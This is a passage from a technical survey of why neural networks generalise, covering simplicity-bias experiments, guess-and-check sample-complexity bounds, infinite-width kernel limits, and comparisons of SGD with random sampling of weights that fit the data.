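There are too many functions to apply the formula to each one, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity. For each value of K, they averaged (1 − ε)ⁿ over the five functions with the fewest errors and multiplied the result by P(K). The average depends only on the data and peaks near the target's complexity, more sharply as n grows. P(K) depends only on the network. At σ = 1, P(K) is flat, so the prediction also peaks near the target's complexity. At σ = 8, P(K) rises steeply with K, which shifts the prediction towards complex functions.

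The predicted distributions were close to those of SGD-trained networks for three targets and several training set sizes. Averaging over one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. The method predicts only the complexity of the solution, not the solution itself, so two samplers could agree on this distribution while choosing different functions. Direct comparisons of SGD with Bayesian sampling test whether the two favour the same functions. Still, the prior, measured without any training, correctly predicted a large difference between two sets of trained networks.

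### Narrow networks and the infinite-width limit

These networks have only 40 neurons in each of 10 layers, so random differences between draws build up from layer to layer, and the kernel can differ noticeably from one network to another. The measured P(f) is therefore not the prior of an infinitely wide network, whose kernel does not vary.

Mingard and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for their question. In a similar experiment with squared error, they calculated the exact posterior for the infinite-width Gaussian process, and it closely matched the results of their small trained networks. This is only indirect support for extending the claim to infinite width, because the experiment compares functions found after training and does not measure how P(f) falls with complexity across the whole prior.

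The kernel results described earlier suggest that an infinitely wide network is biased towards a particular kind of simplicity. In the eight-bit example, most of the prior variance belongs to the constant function and the single bits, which are also simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure. But the parity of all the bits has a tiny eigenvalue, even though a short program can compute it. The upper bound permits such exceptions, but they contradict a literal reading of the claim that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K), where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

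To test larger problems, Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected networks of width 200 on 1,000 MNIST images and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test error rose when they increased σ or added layers, both of which push a tanh network further into the chaotic regime. Lempel-Ziv complexity is unsuitable for such inputs, so they used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the network's decision boundaries are packed around the data. On MNIST, raising σ from 1 to 2 made random networks much more likely to be complex by this measure. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the simpler networks shrank, as it had with seven bits. They could not calculate the data factor for networks this large, so on images they could show only that the pattern is similar.

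Their explanation also requires the images to be simple. An earlier version of the study, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), cites estimates that MNIST images vary in about 15 effective dimensions, out of 784 pixel values, and CIFAR-10 images in about 35, out of 3,072. These estimates describe only the images, and their labelling could still be complex.

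### Whether simplicity depends on the measure

The length of a function's description depends on the language used to describe it. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out that any encoding that gives a hypothesis a short description can be replaced with one that gives it a long description.

Suppose that in the four-bit example we list the eight inputs with an even number of ones first, and then the other eight. Parity now gives 0000000011111111, which needs only three Lempel-Ziv pieces. The function that copies the last bit gives 0110100110010110, the string that parity gave before, which needs seven. The two functions have swapped complexities, but the probability that the network computes each of them has not changed.

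Mingard and colleagues reply that other complexity measures give similar results. There is also a reason to prefer numerical order, since it uses the same input bits that the network receives, whereas the alternative order has parity built into it. The correlation between P(f) and K(f) is therefore a real finding about networks and a family of natural encodings. But it would be circular to say that the network is biased towards simple functions if we had chosen the encoding because it gives short descriptions to functions with high P(f).

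Sterkenburg and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if everyone agreed on a measure. In classical learning theory, a learner restricted to a small enough class of functions provably has similar errors on training data and new data. No comparable theorem shows that a simple individual function is likely to be right. Some bounds apply to individual functions, but they are tight only if the prior suits the data. Calling the preference "Occam's razor" therefore presents a substantial assumption about the data as a general principle of method.

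This criticism affects the label more than the experiments, because Mingard and colleagues say that generalisation requires structured data as well as a simplicity bias. In their seven-bit tests they chose the targets and measured them on the same scale as the prior, so they knew the two matched. For real data, the match is inferred from the networks' success. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible justifications for it, including that scientists collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.

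### The comparison with Solomonoff induction

A prior close to 2^(−K) looks like Solomonoff's, and if the likeness were real, it would contradict Hebbar's contrast between the two priors. Mingard and colleagues make the comparison, but in the 2023 version they leave open whether the connection is superficial or profound, and in the 2025 version they call it an interesting direction to explore.

Sterkenburg concludes that treating the network's prior as a proxy for Solomonoff's "does not seem very useful, or even meaningful". Solomonoff induction has its special status because it eventually predicts correctly on any computable sequence. That guarantee comes from including every computable hypothesis. Any method that a computer can run loses it, and resembling Solomonoff's prior does not restore any of it. The resemblance is also too easy to achieve, because for any computable predictor one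 can choose a universal computer and a limit on computation under which the predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg sees the measured bias as a starting point for asking which kinds of data it suits.

The network's prior has the same exponential form as Solomonoff's, but it ranks some functions very differently. For example, the parity of all the input bits is easy to learn with Solomonoff induction but is one of the hardest functions for a fully connected kernel.

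### What the referees disputed

The published reviews of the 2025 paper contain two serious objections. One anonymous referee rejected it twice, arguing that nobody uses 10-layer networks of width 40 on seven bits and that such a small experiment cannot support a claim about deep networks in general. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists routinely learn about real magnets from highly simplified models, and that the puzzle of why a network does not overfit already arises in full when there are 2⁶⁴ ways to fit its training data. They also added an experiment with 128 input bits, in which an ordinary network generalised on simple targets, one with slightly larger σ did not generalise at all, and neither could learn complex targets. This is good evidence that the effect is not limited to seven-bit inputs, though the experiment still used fully connected networks and artificial targets.

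Another referee asked what the paper adds to kernel theory, which already explains generalisation in very wide networks by how well the target matches the kernel. Mingard and colleagues answered that kernel theory can be used to calculate the error for a given task but does not explain why the task and the kernel match. They argued that explaining the match also requires considering all the functions the network could have learned but did not, and that the balance between 2ᴷ and 2^(−K) describes that whole space. The referee accepted this and recommended publication.

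The reply is only partly convincing. Simplicity can be measured without knowing the kernel, so "networks learn simple targets" is more informative than "networks learn targets that match their kernel". But the reply does not explain why real targets should be simple, which leaves part of the referee's question unanswered. Louis also accepts that the theory is too broad to explain why one architecture does better than another on particular data, for example why convolutional networks do better on images.

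### When a simplicity bias helps

If the bias is useful only for suitable data, a weaker bias should do better on some tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for such tasks by changing the nonlinearity, which they represented as a curve through about 50 adjustable points. In each round of their search for the best curve, they trained a network from new random weights with the current curve, then adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out validation data. They measured a trained network's complexity by following straight lines between pairs of training inputs and adding up how much the output rose and fell along the way.

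On four standard image classification datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, the learned activation functions gave almost no improvement over ReLU. Searches that started from ReLU ended at a smooth version of it that closely resembles GeLU, which is already widely used. The simplicity bias of ordinary networks seems to suit these tasks very well.

When Teney and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the class number of the same images as a numerical value, ReLU networks became much less accurate. The learned nonlinearities gave clear improvements, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. The images and classes had not changed, so the value of a simplicity bias depends on how the task is posed as well as on the data.

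They also tested 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. Standard MLPs generally did worse than decision trees, but MLPs with learned nonlinearities matched them. On some datasets, simple functions were best and ReLU did quite well, while on others the most accurate networks were much more complex.

On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, networks with ReLU and networks with learned nonlinearities reached different accuracies at the same measured complexity. Two priors can therefore favour different functions that are equally simple, and a single number such as K cannot capture that difference.

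## Why a mixture of neurons needs more data than a choice among networks

A prior can favour simple functions even when the data a learner needs grows exponentially with a function's complexity in bits, because the two claims concern different quantities. Mingard and colleagues draw whole networks and consider how often one of them computes a given function, while Hebbar considers the share p of neurons in a single wide network that compute it.

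Let p be the probability that a random neuron computes the target, and q the probability that a whole random network does. A mixture of neurons needs about 1/p examples, while a learner that chooses among whole networks needs a number that grows with log(1/q). These results are consistent because, for a very wide network, q can be close to zero even when many neurons compute the target.

### Many draws but few examples

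Guess and check draws random networks until one gets all n training labels right. If a random network computes the target with probability q, this takes at most 1/q draws on average, since such a network always passes. We can treat the draws as a list of about 1/q networks fixed before the data arrive. A network on the list that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs gets n random examples right with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The expected number of networks with at least this error rate that pass is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/q, which becomes small once n exceeds ln(1/q)/ε.

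Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this into a precise guarantee. If q is below 1/2 and δ is below 1/5, guess and check has an error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ as soon as

n > [ln(1/q) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

The table uses ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column gives the number of examples needed for perfect features to supply half of the fit in Hebbar's toy model.

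| q or p | Draws for guess and check, about 1/q | Examples for guess and check | Examples for a mixture of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹⁰ | 1,024 | 180 | 1,023 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 1 million | 249 | 1 million |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 1.1 trillion | 388 | 1.1 trillion |

The two columns of examples are based on different standards of success, so only their growth can be compared. Guess and check still needs exponential computing time, but not exponential data.

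The same argument supports the volume hypothesis, which says that networks generalise well in most of the part of weight space that fits the data. If q = 2⁻⁴⁰ and n = 1,000, then for all but about one training set in 85,000, networks with an error rate of 10% or more fill less than 1/85,000 of that part. This share falls exponentially as n grows.

### How redundancy makes small networks common

The guarantee is useful only if q is not too small. Buzaglo and colleagues use a simple example to explain how a uniform distribution over descriptions can favour simple functions. Suppose we draw strings of 1,000 random bits, and a computer reads each string as a program but ignores everything after an end marker. A program that takes 40 bits, including the marker, leaves the other 960 bits free, so a fraction 2⁻⁴⁰ of all strings run it. Shorter programs are therefore more probable, even though all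 strings are equally probable. This preference would disappear if we drew uniformly from the valid programs without their padding.

Wide networks contain similar padding. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. A large network can therefore implement a small one in a huge number of ways.

Buzaglo and colleagues use this to bound q from below. They assume that a narrow "teacher" network produces the labels without noise, and that the wide "student" has the same depth. Each weight takes one of Q possible values, including zero, and the prior is uniform over them. The nonlinearity must output zero when its input is zero.

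The parity of three out of 30 bits is a convenient test. If s is the sum of the three relevant bits, coded as ±1, their product is

−1 + max(0, s + 3) − 2 max(0, s + 1) + 2 max(0, s − 1).

So a ReLU network with three hidden neurons computes this parity, and all its weights are whole numbers from −4 to 3, which gives Q = 8. To copy it into a network with one hidden layer of width N, we have to fix the 93 incoming weights and biases of three neurons, all N outgoing weights and the output bias. Each takes the right value with probability 1/8, so

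ln(1/q) ≤ (N + 94) × ln 8.

The bound is 202 nats for N = 3, 403 for N = 100 and 2,275 for N = 1,000. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.

The cost of extra width depends on the architecture. In a deep network, the student has to fix the weights from every neuron in one layer to each copied neuron in the next, so the bound grows with the product of the two widths. If each neuron also has a scale parameter, as in networks with batch normalisation, setting that parameter and the bias to zero silences the neuron. Consider 30 inputs, three hidden layers, a teacher of width 10 and a student of width 1,000:

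| Network | Weights that must take particular values |
|---|---|
| Teacher alone | 541 |
| Student with scale parameters | 6,512 |
| Ordinary student | 21,331 |
| Ordinary student, if every weight mattered | 2,034,001 |

Multiplying these numbers by ln Q gives the bound on ln(1/q). The student therefore needs far less data than its size suggests, though considerably more than the teacher would.

We do not know whether such teachers exist for real tasks. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate how small a teacher would have to be for their bound to explain the accuracy of standard image networks on ImageNet. For ResNet18, which has a test error of 30%, the teacher could have at most one eighth as many channels per layer, or about 241,000 weights. For ResNet50, which has an error of 25%, it could have at most one twentieth as many, or about 159,000 weights. Nobody has found these teachers, and ordinary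 training might fail to find them even if they exist.

A version of the theorem also covers continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, provided the data lie at least a minimum angle from the boundaries at which the teacher's neurons switch on. For generic data, Buzaglo and colleagues found that this angle was close to the limit of numerical precision, so the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

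### Zero error from real-valued labels

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, obtain a stronger conclusion in a different setting. They draw a random network from those that fit the training data exactly, and prove that its error on new inputs is zero with probability 1 once

n ≥ D − D₀ + 1.

Here D is the dimension of the weight space, and D₀ is the dimension of the set of weights that compute the teacher's function exactly. Each real-valued label imposes one equation on the weights, which typically removes one dimension from the set of networks that still fit. After at most D − D₀ such reductions, almost all remaining networks agree with the teacher everywhere.

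In linear regression with b independent inputs, only one setting of the weights is right, so D₀ = 0 and the threshold is b + 1. Redundancy lowers the threshold relative to the number of weights. Suppose a network has 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 1,000 tanh neurons and no biases, for a total of 31,000 weights. If it learns from a teacher with three hidden neurons, setting the output weights of the other 997 neurons to zero leaves their 29,910 incoming weights free, so 1,091 examples are enough. Yoshida and colleagues also report cases in which adding parameters leaves the threshold unchanged or even lowers it.

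The theorem requires noise-free labels and a student that can match the teacher exactly. It also requires continuously distributed inputs, so it does not apply to parities of bits. The student must be an analytic function of its inputs and weights, which excludes ReLU. Exact real-valued labels can carry unlimited information, so the threshold depends on the number of dimensions and not on how improbable the right weights are under the prior. For networks that fit almost exactly, the theorem guarantees a small error instead of zero.

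In both of these examples with one hidden layer, the number of examples grows with N, so neither bound says anything about infinite width.

### The same count for an infinitely wide network

At infinite width we can calculate the prior cost from the kernel, because a random network computes a sum of eigenfunctions whose Gaussian coefficients have the eigenvalues as their variances. For the network to compute one eigenfunction ψ with eigenvalue λ, the coefficient of ψ has to be close to 1 and all the others close to 0. The density of a Gaussian with variance λ is e^(−1/(2λ)) times as large at 1 as it is at 0. For a small tolerance, this gives

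ln(1/q) ≈ 1/(2λ) + (cost of being close to zero everywhere).

The last term depends on the tolerance but is the same for every target, so it does not affect which targets the prior favours. For a target made of several eigenfunctions, the first term becomes half the sum of the squared coefficients, each divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. Vaintrob and Hänni use the same weighted sum to measure how far a function is from a typical draw of the prior.

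In the table below, the kernel is scaled so that the total prior variance is 1. The first three rows use the eight-bit ReLU example, and the last row uses the largest eigenvalue that any fully connected kernel can give a parity of three bits out of 30. The last column is the logarithm of the number of functions in the class.

| Target | Eigenvalue λ | Prior cost, 1/(2λ) | Cost of naming it within its class |
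|---|---|---|---|
| Constant function | 0.34 | 1.5 nats | 0 |
| One of eight single bits | 0.0625 | 8 nats | 2.1 nats |
| One of 28 two-bit parities | about 0.005 | about 100 nats | 3.3 nats |
| One of 4,060 three-bit parities | at most 1/4,060 | at least 2,030 nats | 8.3 nats |

A fair comparison must count the nats needed to specify a small network that computes the parity, not only those needed to name the parity. The three-neuron network above takes 202 nats in total, including the choice of bits, which is about a tenth of what the kernel needs. The gap is much larger for parities of ten bits out of 30. There are about 30 million such parities, so the kernel needs at least 15 million nats. A ReLU network with ten hidden neurons can compute one of them with 321 weights and biases, which take about 1,100 nats to specify if each has one of 32 values.

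The prior also shows how little the first labels contribute to learning with a kernel. An example is the kernel that weights all 4,060 three-bit parities equally. The negative log prior density of n labels, again leaving out the part that does not depend on the labels, is ½**t**ᵀ**K**⁻¹**t**. For parity labels this averages half a nat per example until n approaches 4,060. The total is therefore about 50 nats for a hundred parity labels and about 51 for a hundred coin flips, so the prior assigns almost the same density to the pattern as to noise.

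In the toy model, the target is an eigenfunction with an eigenvalue of about Hebbar's p, so log(1/q) is about 1/(2p), or 2ᶜ/2 nats, plus a term common to all targets. For C = 10, one neuron in 1,024 computes the target. Even without that common term, the probability that the whole network does so is about e⁻⁵¹², or 10⁻²²². Guess and check needs only about log(1/q) examples, but at infinite width this number is exponential in C, which agrees with Hebbar's estimate.

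This is compatible with the simplicity bias that Mingard and colleagues measured, because their upper bound allows some functions with short programs, such as parities, to be very improbable.

### Exact inference does not remove the cost

Bayesian conditioning does not avoid the problem, even though it selects whole networks that each fit the data. *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the prior over functions converges to a Gaussian process as width grows, the exact posterior converges to the posterior of that process. The proof requires the likelihood to be a continuous, bounded function of the network's outputs on the training inputs.

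They checked this by rejection sampling on a very small dataset, using networks with three hidden layers. For each width from 1 to 1,000, they drew two million random networks and accepted each with a probability that depended on how well it fit the data. Between 3,187 and 8,596 networks were accepted at each width. As width increased, the mean and covariance of the accepted networks' predictions approached those of the NNGP kernel but remained clearly different from those of the NTK.

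Strict guess and check on yes-or-no labels does not satisfy the continuity condition, because a network switches from rejected to accepted when an output crosses zero. But the conclusion still holds, because the probability that an output is exactly zero is itself zero under the limiting process. The average prediction of the accepted networks is therefore a weighted sum of the n kernel functions centred on the training inputs, so the lower bounds on parity apply to it.

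The number of examples exact inference needs therefore depends on the prior. Under Vaintrob and Hänni's mean-field prior, conditioning on numerical labels can learn the parity of all b bits from polynomially many examples, whereas the standard prior needs exponentially many. *Generalization and infinite width* describes choosing between these limits as choosing how strongly to regularise the weights as the network widens.

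The advantage requires a criterion that depends on the size of the output, such as squared error. Dividing an output by N instead of √N never changes its sign, so if guess and check uses only signs, it accepts exactly the same networks under both scalings (assuming no output bias). An infinitely wide network then behaves like a Gaussian process under either scaling.

*Generalization and infinite width* also suggests that the scalings may differ less sharply in networks that learn many tasks at once. The tasks share a limited total weight norm, so each is regularised more strongly than it would be alone. Under standard scaling, each small circuit could then behave as if it had mean-field scaling. The theorem does not establish this proposal about large models.

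### Whether sampled infinite networks learn features

In May 2021, commenters on *Parsing Chris Mingard on Neural Networks*, a post that summarises the work on simplicity bias, disagreed about this question. A sceptic argued that infinitely wide networks sampled at random cannot learn features, and conjectured that conditioning on the data leaves the functions of the hidden neurons unchanged. A defender of random sampling replied that a Gaussian process describes only the network's outputs, so the hidden layers might still change even though the kernel formulas do not show it.

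Hron and colleagues showed that, under the standard prior, the weights keep their prior distribution in the infinite-width limit, apart from the bias of the output layer. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) also concludes that the sums entering the last hidden layer have the same posterior as prior.

Buzaglo and colleagues note that the relative entropy between the posterior and the prior is exactly −ln P(data), where P(data) is the probability that a random network fits the training set. If 100 yes-or-no labels are about as hard to fit as 100 coin flips, the relative entropy is about 69 nats, however wide the network is. Under the prior, the neurons' incoming weights are independent, so the changes in their separate distributions can add up to at most 69 nats. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, that is an average of at most 0.007 nats per neuron, and the average goes to zero as the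 layer widens. Under mean-field scaling with numerical labels, the total relative entropy grows in proportion to the width, so each neuron's distribution can change by a fixed amount.

Infinite width alone therefore does not rule out feature learning in a sampled network. Another exception is when the weights have heavy tails or share random scales, because the limiting kernel can then be random. *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025) shows that conditioning on the data then reweights the possible kernels, and that the posterior over kernels equals the prior if the kernel is deterministic.

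The defender's argument about narrow networks is stronger. If a network is barely large enough to represent the target, random early layers will almost never be good enough, so any sample that fits must have unusual weights throughout. Guess and check can find such weights without gradient descent. The limit theorems do not contradict this, and Hron and colleagues warn that we can infer little about any particular finite network from their result about weights.

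The defender also conjectured that learned features mainly let a network be smaller and do not improve its inductive bias. The parity results are evidence against this as a general claim, because a network with frozen features still needs the extra data even at unlimited width.

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* may be too sceptical in doubting that kernel limits can implement anything like a simplicity prior over a large class of functions. The parity results support that doubt if simplicity means program length, but not for every kind of simplicity, since the kernel favours constant functions and single bits. Efficient learning also doesn't always require features that change, since Solomonoff induction learns efficiently without any features to adapt.

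## Whether gradient training selects what random sampling would select

Guess and check, which draws random weights until a network fits the training data, is not how useful networks are trained, so its guarantees matter in practice only if gradient training finds similar functions. Experiments on this question have led to opposite conclusions, partly because they used very different amounts of data.

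### The case for the prior and the case for the optimiser

Those who credit the architecture for generalisation point out that the functions that fit a training set occupy very unequal volumes of weight space. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argue that when volumes differ this much, the number of starting points from which SGD reaches a function should roughly follow the function's volume. If one function's volume is 10²⁰ times another's, an optimiser would need an extremely strong bias towards the smaller one to reach it more often.

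Mingard and colleagues also separate the question of why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all from the question of how tuning can improve a network that already generalises. Plain gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, generalises almost as well as SGD and its variants, so they think the optimiser mostly matters for the second question.

Those who credit the optimiser reply that gradient descent favours some solutions over others. In linear regression, it finds the exact fit with the smallest weights, as Hebbar's argument assumed. Peleg and Hein (2024) cite further examples in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training example. Large step sizes push SGD towards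 features that vary in only a few independent directions.

A preference for large margins can give lower test error than random sampling, as a small example shows. Suppose the training set has one input at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1, and the classifier is the sign of wx + c. Any boundary between the two inputs fits. The classifier with the largest margin has its boundary at 0, while guess and check, with w and c drawn from standard Gaussians, accepts boundaries throughout the interval. Suppose also that the true boundary is drawn in the same way as the accepted ones, and that the test inputs are spread evenly between −1 and +1. The classifier with the largest margin then gets 22% of test inputs wrong on average, compared with 30% for a randomly sampled one.

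In this example, the optimiser does better because it picks the middle of the range of solutions. The prior is exactly right, so the advantage cannot come from better information about which functions are likely. A majority vote of many sampled classifiers would also put the boundary at 0 and have the same 22% error rate. SGD can therefore beat a typical random network even if the prior supplies all the useful information. The difference between an average and a single network matters for real images too, since the average prediction of the NNGP posterior beat individually trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10.

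### Counting the functions that SGD finds

Mingard and colleagues made the first direct test. For individual functions, they estimated both the probability that SGD, started from new random weights, ends at the function and the function's posterior probability. Their later experiments with seven input bits compared only the complexity of the solutions.

Mingard and colleagues identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, because they could not record its output on every possible image. With two classes, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label these images. In the main experiment, they trained a million networks with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons to tell even from odd digits in 10,000 MNIST images, using squared error. They stopped each network after its first pass through the data with no training errors and counted how often each labelling appeared.

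Guess and check is infeasible with 10,000 examples, so they estimated the posterior from the infinite-width limit. They calculated the exact posterior of the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel, sampled a million sets of outputs for the test images from it, and kept only the sign of each output.

The two samples shared 913 labellings, which made up 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the draws from the Gaussian process posterior. A few dozen labellings accounted for 90% of each sample, and the probabilities that the two methods gave to each of these usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

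Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations on clothing images (Fashion-MNIST), film reviews and a small dataset of measurements of the ionosphere, using fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Adding pooling to a convolutional network raised the probability of the labelling with the fewest errors under both methods. The match was looser, probably because many of these experiments used cross-entropy, for which the posterior has no exact formula and had to be approximated.

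The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a labelling is roughly the product of 100 probabilities, one for each image. Since the networks made fewer than two errors on average, nearly all of these probabilities must be close to 0 or 1. The test therefore mostly shows that the two methods get the same few difficult images wrong about equally often.

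The estimate also depends entirely on infinite width, so the experiment compares finite trained networks with an infinitely wide Bayesian one and does not sample the finite network's own posterior. Mingard and colleagues chose wide networks to make the Gaussian process a good approximation, but kernel theory already predicts that gradient descent and the posterior give similar results for wide networks. The squared-error posterior also differs slightly from the posterior that guess and check would sample from.

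The agreement also weakened when the labels were noisy. After Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, SGD did much worse than the Gaussian process, with an average error of 13.4% compared with 5.8%. The labellings found by both methods made up 99.3% of the posterior sample but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. Mingard and colleagues attribute this to the posterior's weaker bias under noisy labels, which leaves more room for other influences on training.

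Changing the training settings had smaller effects. With cross-entropy loss and Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the error on MNIST was 1.13% with batches of 32 examples and 2.67% with batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate for the larger batches lowered their error to 2.14%. The increase from 1.13% to 2.67% is small compared with the error rate of random guessing, but it more than doubles the number of mistakes.

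### Guess and check on finite networks

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023), which proposed the volume hypothesis, Chiang, Ni and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by applying guess and check to finite networks. They compared the accepted networks with SGD-trained ones that had a similar training loss, adjusted for the size of the weights, and found similar test accuracy. They concluded that the architecture is mainly responsible for generalisation, and that widening a network increases the volume of its good solutions.

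Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment and traced the result to the way Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. Each initial weight was drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, an unusually large range. This made the outputs large, so as soon as a network labelled every example correctly, its loss and gradients were close to zero. Training practically stopped there, with the decision boundary still close to some of the examples.

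They tested this on 2,000 small convolutional networks, each trained on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialisation, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because in a ReLU network without biases, like these, multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number never changes the sign of the output.

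Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had accepted. These networks already fit the training data, but SGD improved nearly all of them. They ended up with about the same accuracy and margins as networks that SGD had trained from scratch.

The claim about width depended on how Chiang and colleagues adjusted the loss. They divided the outputs by the product of the weight matrices' norms, which can grow with width even if the function stays the same. Wider random networks looked better when compared at the same adjusted loss, but looked worse when Peleg and Hein divided instead by the network's steepest response to a change in its input. Peleg and Hein therefore based their conclusions on average accuracy, which needs no such adjustment.

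They measured this average for convolutional networks, MLPs and small residual networks (whose layers add their outputs to their inputs), with up to 32 training examples from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR-10. Extra width clearly improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check. The probability that a random network fits the training set also stayed the same as width grew, so the larger margins and higher accuracy of wide trained networks must come from SGD.

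Extra depth, by contrast, made random networks less likely to fit the training data and less accurate when they did. Networks trained with SGD either performed the same or also got worse. Peleg and Hein attribute this to the architecture, but note that deeper networks can do better with more data.

The training sets were so small because the number of attempts needed for guess and check rises steeply with the number of training examples. Guessing labels by coin flip would take about 4.3 billion attempts to match 32 of them. Random networks need fewer attempts than coin flips, but still too many for training sets of thousands of examples.

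Very small training sets may also be unusually favourable to the optimiser. Peleg and Hein's narrowest network became much more accurate when trained on 400 examples, so good weights for it exist, but neither method finds them from only a few examples. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) offer a reason in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*. They found that solutions reached with more data fill less volume than ordinary solutions when both are measured on a small training set, so with little data the best solutions are a small minority of those that fit.

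### A proof that width can defeat random sampling

Peleg and Hein found that width did not help guess and check. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that width can make guess and check useless in a simplified problem, where the network must recover an unknown matrix from n measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. The network's output is a product of weight matrices, with or without a nonlinearity between them.

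In the experiments, the unknown matrix is five-by-five and has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the same row. Nine numbers are enough to specify such a matrix, so 15 measurements can determine all 25 entries. But the measurements leave ten independent directions unconstrained for a learner that does not favour low-rank matrices.

As the width N grows, the entries of the random product approach independent Gaussians. Measuring 15 combinations of independent, equally variable Gaussians gives no information about the ten directions orthogonal to them. In the limit, guess and check therefore does no better in those ten directions than a single random draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference from chance shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. The theorem covers linear networks and networks with odd nonlinearities, for which φ(−u) = −φ(u), such as tanh.

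This is the kernel limit again, with a kernel that treats the columns of the matrix as unrelated. Gradient descent can avoid this limit: Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that gradient descent recovers the matrix accurately in linear networks with two weight matrices, provided the measurements are varied enough. They describe the contrast as the first proven case in which guess and check does worse than gradient descent.

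However, the theorem for gradient descent requires the variance of the initial weights, before the usual scaling with width, to shrink at least as fast as N^(−13.5). The theorem for guess and check keeps that variance fixed as the network widens. The two results therefore differ in starting weights as well as in method. The guess-and-check theorem also fixes how closely an accepted network must fit the measurements, so it leaves open whether a stricter requirement at each width would help.

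Depth has the opposite effect in this problem. A product of many random square matrices is usually close to rank one, so a deep random network already favours low-rank answers like the target. Alexander and colleagues prove that for a target of rank one, the probability that guess and check generalises badly falls in proportion to one over the depth. The proof assumes linear layers, with the weights rescaled to keep the product at a fixed size. Their experiments, with up to ten layers of width five, showed the same improvement. Peleg and Hein found that depth hurts on images, so depth evidently helps random sampling only when it shifts the prior towards the target.

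### Measuring volumes without guessing

Methods from statistical physics can estimate the volume of good and bad solutions even when they are too rare to find by guess and check. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) used such a method on a small fully connected network that had to separate points on a spiral. Among weights with no training errors, the most common test accuracy was very high, and it rose with depth.

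Yang, Zhang and colleagues extended this to more tasks and larger training sets in *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026). They simulated the weights as moving particles to estimate how much of weight space has each combination of training loss and test performance. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that in many of these models, the most common test performance at low training loss matched or exceeded that of carefully tuned SGD. In one example, this advantage of typical solutions disappeared once the network was wide enough.

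Pakman and colleagues noticed that studies reaching opposite conclusions had used very different amounts of data. They therefore tested training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among the ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Every weight in their networks was either +1 or −1, so volume meant the number of weight settings. The base network had one convolutional layer followed by a hidden layer of 64 neurons, and 75,958 weights in total. A wider version had 128 hidden neurons, and a deeper one had a second convolutional layer.

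They wanted to know g(A, Q), the number of weight settings that label A training images and Q test images correctly. The Wang–Landau method estimates these numbers with a random walk:

1. Start with the same estimate of g for every pair (A, Q).
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, here about three to nine, and work out the new A and Q.
3. Accept the change with probability g(old pair)/g(new pair), or always if this ratio is above 1.
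4. Multiply the estimate for the current pair by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718.
5. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, replace f by its square root, reset the visit counts and continue.

Suppose one pair has 1,000 times as many weight settings as another. At first, the walk spends most of its time at the more common pair, so step 4 keeps raising that pair's estimate. Step 3 then makes the walk less likely to return to it. The visits even out only when the estimates also differ by a factor of about 1,000. Lowering f makes the corrections smaller, and Pakman and colleagues stopped once ln f had fallen from 1 to 2⁻¹⁷.

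To save time, they considered only networks with at most five training errors and a test accuracy within a ten-percentage-point range around the peak. They divided this range among several walks that exchanged networks where their parts overlapped. The longest run still took 645 hours.

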